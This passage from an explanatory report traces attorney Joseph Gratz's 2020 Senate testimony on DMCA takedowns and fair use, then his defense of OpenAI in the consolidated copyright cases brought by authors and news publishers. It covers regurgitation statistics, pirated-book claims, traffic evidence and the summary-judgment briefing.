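Gratz proposed two changes to section 512(f). First, he wanted senders to be liable for unreasonable notices. He said the sincere-belief rule, which had defeated Troy Augusto's counterclaim against UMG, rewarded "a pure heart but an empty head". Second, he wanted statutory damages, which are sums fixed by law that a victim can collect without proving a financial loss. A candidate whose advertisement is taken down in the last week of a campaign, for example, suffers harm but would struggle to put a price on it. Both changes would apply equally to people who send false counter-notices.

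He admitted that neither would have helped Retraction Watch, because its opponent had vanished. For such cases he suggested requiring the sender to put up money in advance as a bond. He also wanted to protect intermediaries that refuse a notice because they reasonably believe it is false. Automattic gave up its safe harbor for the disputed material whenever it refused such a notice, and few companies would take that risk.

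### One song, three videos

Some copyright owners wanted a "stay-down" rule, which would require a service that had removed a work once to block every later upload of it. Gratz opposed mandatory filtering, writing, "Fair use is all about context, and machines can't consider context."

He gave the example of one song used in three political videos. In the first, the song is playing in the background at a rally where a speaker says something newsworthy, which is clearly fair use. In the second, a campaign sets its advertisement to the song. This may be fair use if the music is part of the message, as when an advertisement attacks the politician Beto O'Rourke with a recording by his old band, but it may not be if the campaign only wants a cheerful mood. In the third, a candidate posts an entire popular music video to attract viewers, which is infringement. A filter would detect the same song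 in all three videos and block them all. This was true of the filters of 2020, but current AI models can distinguish the three uses and work through the fair use factors, though they cannot settle cases on which judges themselves disagree.

Gratz could point to mistakes that filters had made. The week before the hearing, YouTube's filter had interrupted a *Star Trek* panel organized by the show's own producers, apparently because of the show's sound effects. He did not object to voluntary filters, or to software that finds possible infringements for a person to review.

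He also defended the flexible rule on repeat infringers, which requires a service to close their accounts "in appropriate circumstances" to keep the safe harbor. Gratz wanted services to consider whether the complaints were valid and whether the user had an arguable fair use defense. He noted that the Supreme Court had struck down a law barring convicted sex offenders from social media, and argued that a teenager who uploaded too many clips of her favorite show should not face a lifetime ban.

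### The rightsholders' case and his written answers

Most of the witnesses for copyright owners spoke before Gratz, and a Senate vote cut short the questions to his panel, so there was little direct debate. Oda summarized their testimony in *Senate IP Subcommittee Hearing Addresses Intersection of DMCA and Fair Use*. Mickey Osterreicher of the National Press Photographers Association said the DMCA put an "insurmountable" burden on photographers, who had to chase copies from site to site. He thought online services benefited from keeping fair use vague. Yolanda Adams, a gospel singer, wanted any use that reduced an artist's ability to earn a living treated as infringement, and urged campaigns to ask permission. Jacqueline Charlesworth, who represents songwriters, testified after Gratz and came closest to answering him. She said that simply adding a song to a campaign video does not transform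 the song, and that musicians have First Amendment interests too.

Gratz's song example is compatible with Charlesworth's point, since he accepted that some campaign advertisements infringe. They differed more over who should bear the harm from mistakes. Blocking the rally video silences a speaker, but leaving up an infringing advertisement can associate a musician with a candidate she opposes. The Illusion of More's *DMCA Hearing IV*, a blog post sympathetic to copyright owners, doubted that Congress could do much to reconcile fair use with the takedown system. It also suggested that large platforms invoked their users' fair use rights to protect their own advertising income.

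Christopher Mohr spoke for a software trade association whose members both own copyrights and host other people's material. In *How Does the DMCA Contemplate Limitations and Exceptions Like Fair Use?*, Mohr (2020) saw no case for rewriting the law and said that counter-notices already protected users from excessive claims. The Copyright Office had found that copyright owners almost never contest a counter-notice, because they will not sue within ten days.

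After the hearing, the senators sent Gratz further questions. In *Responses of Joseph C. Gratz to Chairman Tillis's Questions for the Record*, he explained why he thought counter-notices were not enough. Someone who earns nothing from a video has little reason to risk a lawsuit over it. A counter-notice also requires a home address, which the copyright owner sees, so anonymous critics cannot use it safely. His argument was supported by the experience of another witness, Rick Beato, a musician who teaches on YouTube with short excerpts from famous songs. Beato said he never claimed fair use in response to a notice because it would waste time and money.

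Senator Chris Coons asked whether copyright owners who file millions of notices a year could be expected to consider fair use each time. Gratz said they could, because such owners are usually large companies with lawyers and most uses need only a quick look by a person. He was more lenient toward large online services because he thought close attention to individual notices might not be practical for them. Both have the same problem of volume, and he did not explain why only the services should get this allowance.

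Senator Thom Tillis, the chairman, asked whether Congress itself should define fair use. Gratz preferred to leave it to the courts, which can weigh the facts of each case and adapt to new technology. He thought people would find ways around a fixed formula, such as a permitted percentage of a work. He conceded that this makes the law less predictable, and quoted Chief Justice John Roberts's remark that relying on fair use means "to roll the dice". Some people would avoid lawful uses because even a successful defense is expensive. He still thought flexibility was worth these drawbacks, although they most affect the people he had described as unable to afford a lawsuit. His proposal to protect services that refuse doubtful notices would have helped some of those people stay out of court.

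## Morrison Foerster and the OpenAI cases, 2022 to 2026

Gratz had told the senators that judges could adapt fair use to new technology. Within a few years, he was a partner at Morrison Foerster, a much larger firm than his previous one, and was asking judges to apply fair use to generative AI.

### The merger and the AI clients

Morrison Foerster (2022) announced on October 12 that Durie Tangri would join it at the start of 2023. It expected 36 lawyers to move, 12 of them partners, and wanted their trial experience and knowledge of intellectual property. Daralyn Durie said a global firm would help her colleagues expand their practices. The announcement also names Gratz as a co-founder of Durie Tangri, so LawFuel's trade report was probably repeating it.

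Mark Lemley, who had helped found Durie Tangri, instead became the sixth lawyer at Lex Lumina. In Reuters' *Durie Tangri co-founder Mark Lemley joins small law firm amid MoFo merger* (2022), he called Morrison Foerster "a great firm" but said he was concerned about "the number of conflicts" and his academic freedom. Lawyers generally cannot act against their own firm's clients, and Morrison Foerster, with about a thousand lawyers, had many clients.

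It is unclear whether OpenAI hired Gratz before or after his move to Morrison Foerster. In November 2022, after the merger was announced but before it took effect, programmers sued OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub over Copilot, a tool that writes computer code, so Gratz could have taken on OpenAI's defense at either firm. *Gratz, Joseph C*, a biography from AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers, gives no hiring date. It states that he represents OpenAI and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in all their pending US copyright cases.

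Gratz shares the OpenAI work with two other firms, Latham & Watkins and Keker, Van Nest & Peters. He began his career at Keker, where he defended Troy Augusto.

### A song lyric in court

The Authors Guild, which had lost its earlier suit against Google, sued OpenAI in September 2023 with other plaintiffs including the novelists John Grisham and George R.R. Martin. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, and other publishers followed. In April 2025 a federal panel combined a dozen cases into multidistrict litigation, which put them before one judge, Sidney Stein of the federal district court in Manhattan, for pretrial proceedings.

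The cases concern large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) illustrated how these models are trained with the unfinished phrase "drink red wine with". The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, perhaps 35 percent to "chicken" and 20 percent to "beef". The training software compares this prediction with the actual next word and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. After millions of these adjustments, the model can write new sentences one word at a time. If a passage appears often in the training texts, the model may reproduce it word for word, which researchers call regurgitation.

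At a hearing on January 14, 2025, OpenAI asked Stein to dismiss claims by the Times, the *Daily News* and the Center for Investigative Reporting. The publishers had given examples of ChatGPT returning long passages from their articles. Gratz replied that getting those passages took thousands of attempts and that ChatGPT was not designed to return them. "This isn't a document retrieval system," he said (Allyn, 2025, *'The New York Times' takes OpenAI to court*).

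He also recited the start of the Beatles' "Yesterday" and stopped before the words "far away", which everyone in the room could fill in. According to Digiday's *OpenAI, The New York Times debate copyright infringement of AI tech companies*, he added, "That doesn't mean you have a copy of that song somewhere in your brain."

The publishers' lawyers answered that people can learn the facts in an article without copying it, whereas a model absorbs the wording. Ian Crosby, for the Times, called ChatGPT "substitutional", meaning some people used it in place of the newspaper. Steven Lieberman, for the *Daily News*, accused OpenAI of "free riding" on reporting that ChatGPT finds online and puts into its answers.

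Gratz's comparison supports the argument that a model does not contain a library of articles. It is less helpful when the model reproduces a passage, because a person who has memorized a lyric still needs permission to publish it.

In April 2025 Stein let the main infringement claims proceed. He was not persuaded that the Times's own early reporting on OpenAI weakened its suit, according to Ground News' *Judge doesn’t buy OpenAI argument NYT’s own reporting weakens copyright suit*. But he dismissed the free-riding claim and some of the claims about copyright management information. OpenAI's lawyers have since relied on another part of the ruling, in which he held that a summary does not infringe if it shares only facts and ideas with the original.

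### Pirated books and privileged messages

OpenAI trained two earlier models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, partly on books from Library Genesis, a website that distributes pirated copies. The authors wanted the court to treat the downloading itself as infringement, whatever OpenAI did with the books afterward.

On October 8, 2025, Gratz argued that this "download claim" was new, and that Stein had told the authors not to add claims when they combined their lawsuits. The claim would also bring in authors whose books OpenAI had downloaded but never used, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Authors Spar Over Piracy Claim in AI Training Suit* (2025). Particle News reported that Stein refused to strike the claim, finding that the earlier complaints had given OpenAI enough warning of it.

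The claim could be expensive even if Stein decides that training is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a California judge ruled that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated books for a general library was not. Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion.

The plaintiffs also wanted to know why OpenAI had deleted two sets of pirated books in 2022. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles the exchange of evidence in the case, ordered the company to hand over its lawyers' messages about the deletion. She held that OpenAI had given up attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. The messages could help the plaintiffs show willful infringement, for which a court can award up to $150,000 per work.

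Gratz did not argue the appeal from that order. OpenAI hired Lisa Blatt, a prominent Supreme Court litigator, to write the briefs, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI copyright cases. Robert Van Nest of Keker argued the appeal before Stein on January 16, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reported that Stein called OpenAI's changes of position "not a good look". He still reversed Wang's order, finding that OpenAI had not put its lawyers' advice at issue because it had promised not to claim at trial that it believed in good faith that its conduct was legal.

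### Twenty-four passages in 20 million conversations

On September 4, 2026, OpenAI asked for summary judgment in two briefs, one against the news publishers and one against the authors. Both list the same fourteen lawyers from the three firms, with Gratz first among the four from Morrison Foerster. The brief against the authors cites exhibits to a declaration by Gratz. The signature pages do not show which lawyers wrote which parts.

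The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's 2026 brief against the publishers, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities*. An expert hired by OpenAI searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for text from the publishers' articles. He found 24 instances of word-for-word copying, or about one in every 830,000 conversations (0.00012 percent). The publishers' experts found lower rates for their clients' articles. The longest passages the brief reports from these searches were 29 and 43 words long.

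These numbers are good evidence that people rarely use ChatGPT to read old news articles. They are weaker evidence about the total amount of copying, because more than a billion people use OpenAI's models. At the same rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 copied passages. The count also leaves out close paraphrases.

The choice of conversations could matter too. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more that predated its filter against regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The experts' first reports identified 68 alleged regurgitations in 108 million conversations, presumably the two sets combined. That is a lower rate than 24 in 20 million, so the older conversations do not seem to have contained regurgitations much more often, though the experts used different methods. In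 July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, which they say withheld information about its training data and ChatGPT's output, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

Experts on both sides also tried to make the models regurgitate articles. OpenAI's expert aimed more than 9,400 prompts at 19 articles and recovered an average of 2.3 percent of their text. The publishers' experts used over 250 million prompts, including on models unavailable to the public. They recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles, averaging less than 4.4 percent of the text of each partly copied article. Because the case involves millions of articles, even a small percentage could mean many thousands were partly copied.

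The authors' expert needed more than 5.3 million prompts to get three excerpts of over 300 words. All three came from one of Martin's books. The longest, from *A Game of Thrones*, ran to 1,899 words, about 0.6 percent of the novel.

### The publishers' 10.8 million articles

The publishers filed their own motion the same day. They argue that OpenAI infringed by copying their articles, however rarely ChatGPT repeats them. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, their 92-page brief describes copying at five stages, including collecting the articles, training on them, and consulting web pages to answer questions. The fifth stage is redacted. One of OpenAI's sources was a research collection of 1.8 million Times articles licensed only for noncommercial use.

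The publishers have identified more than 10.8 million articles, about six million of them from the Times. OpenAI's lawyers respond that the publishers' own experts found only 6.3 million in the training data. The publishers want an immediate ruling only on articles that closely match the text in OpenAI's files, and would leave the rest to a jury. For the Times and the *Daily News* group, a close match means that at least 80 percent of an article's three-word sequences appear in that text, along with one identical run of 16 words.

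The two sides also disagree about whether ChatGPT has drawn readers away from the publishers. The economist Avi Goldfarb, hired by OpenAI, studied individual users and found that starting to use ChatGPT did not change how often they visited the publishers' websites. OpenAI's lawyers add that the Times has more subscribers than ever, but this is weaker evidence, since its subscriptions might have grown faster without ChatGPT. The lawyers also say the publishers' experts criticized Goldfarb's study without producing one of their own.

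The publishers cite Microsoft's internal records, which show that people click through to their sites less often from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing searches. They also quote an estimate by the head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that by June 2025 OpenAI collected 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent to a website, compared with 18 for Google. These comparisons show that chatbots send publishers few readers, but not how many chatbot users would otherwise have visited the publishers' sites. OpenAI has the better public evidence on traffic, though redactions cover much of the publishers' case and OpenAI has the burden of proving fair use.

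The publishers' argument is stronger on licensing. In the Google Books case, the Guild's expert had never seen a license for search alone. By January 2025, OpenAI had content deals with the Associated Press, News Corp and Vox Media, although such deals may cover more than training. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argued in an amicus brief that a robust market for training licenses already exists. OpenAI's lawyers answer, as Google's did, that counting lost license fees as market harm is circular. The California judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar case over Meta's models, agreed in 2025.

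### From Google Books to ChatGPT

OpenAI's lawyers use the *Google Books* ruling mainly to defend the copying of whole works. OpenAI copied entire works to extract patterns of language and, like Google, did not make its copies public. Judge Leval had considered how much text readers could see, so the lawyers compare the 4.4 percent average from the forced tests with the 16 percent that researchers extracted from Google's snippets. The comparison is imperfect because an average can be low even if a few articles came out nearly complete.

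They also say Leval's point about readers who need only a fact applies to news, such as the score of a baseball game. They cite the Internet Archive case, which Gratz had argued and lost two years earlier, to show the limits of fair use.

The analogy is less convincing for the pirated books. OpenAI's lawyers point out that Leval judged Google's scanning together with its search service, and they want Stein to treat downloading and training as a single use too. The judge in *Kadrey* took a similar approach. But Google had borrowed its books from libraries that owned them, so Leval did not have to decide whether a good purpose could excuse a pirated source.

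The publishers' broader objection is that ChatGPT, unlike a search index, writes text that competes with theirs, so someone who asks it about the news may not need a newspaper. They calculate that generating a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's prices. They argue that large numbers of such articles would reduce the value of their own even if none copied their sentences, a theory known as market dilution.

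OpenAI's lawyers reply that copyright protects authors' expression but does not protect them from competition. The *Bartz* judge had agreed, comparing the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce too many competing works. Judge Vince Chhabria, in *Kadrey*, thought that dilution could count against fair use and that news might be especially vulnerable, but he ruled for Meta because the authors had not produced enough evidence. Stein does not have to follow either judge.

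*Google Books* cannot settle this question, because Leval had no reason to consider the effect of competing works written by machines. His reasoning about facts also offers less protection when an answer closely follows an article's wording and structure, which is most likely when ChatGPT has just looked up the article.

OpenAI calls this web search feature Browse and defends it separately. Its lawyers say that in more than 96 percent of the alleged instances of copying, Browse received only a short search result from Bing and never requested the article. They also argue that publishers gave implied permission by not blocking Browse. A website can block automated visitors with a file called robots.txt, and OpenAI announced in March 2023 that Browse would obey it. Times employees discussed the announcement on April 1, but the newspaper waited nearly a year to block Browse.

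The Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither side, thinks the training is probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### Missing bylines

The publishers also accuse OpenAI of violating section 1202 by removing bylines and other copyright management information from the training texts. OpenAI's lawyers say its software extracted readable prose from web pages full of computer code, and that any lost bylines were a side effect. CoreLogic's software had lost photographers' metadata in a similar way, but the brief doesn't cite *Stevens v. CoreLogic*. It relies on newer cases such as *McGucken v. Shutterstock* (2026), in which the Second Circuit ruled for a company that had stripped metadata mainly to avoid viruses and protect privacy.

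They add that removing a byline to make a fair use cannot assist infringement, because fair use is not infringement. This argument fails if Stein rejects the fair use defense. They also argue that the missing bylines concealed nothing, citing their expert, who reviewed the 68 alleged regurgitations and concluded that users would have recognized the source in 63. Gratz made a related point at the January 2025 hearing, saying the publishers had no "plausible story" of how keeping the information would have helped them.

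### The wait for a ruling

The US Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI on September 3, 2026, according to PPC Land and Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*. The department argued that courts should judge training separately from a model's later output, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. It also rejected the market dilution theory, which the copyright scholar Matthew Sag noted with approval. Stein does not have to accept the government's view.

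In October the news organizations asked Stein not to rule that training is fair use. They said the technology companies wanted to be free to copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. On November 6 Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, listed record companies, screenwriters and the free-expression group PEN America on the plaintiffs' side. Library associations, the Authors Alliance and EFF supported the defense. EFF had defended Augusto and the Internet Archive alongside Gratz, who sits on its advisory board, but there is no sign that he worked on its brief. Keyerra Harfield (2026) of the Copyright Alliance, which had filed for the plaintiffs, reported that most of the 52 briefs she counted supported copyright owners.

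Stein's decision will be the first in the Second Circuit on whether training language models is fair use, and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims, according to Sag's *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* (2026). The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reported that summary judgment briefing in the authors' case was complete by November 24, but that Stein had not yet scheduled a hearing.
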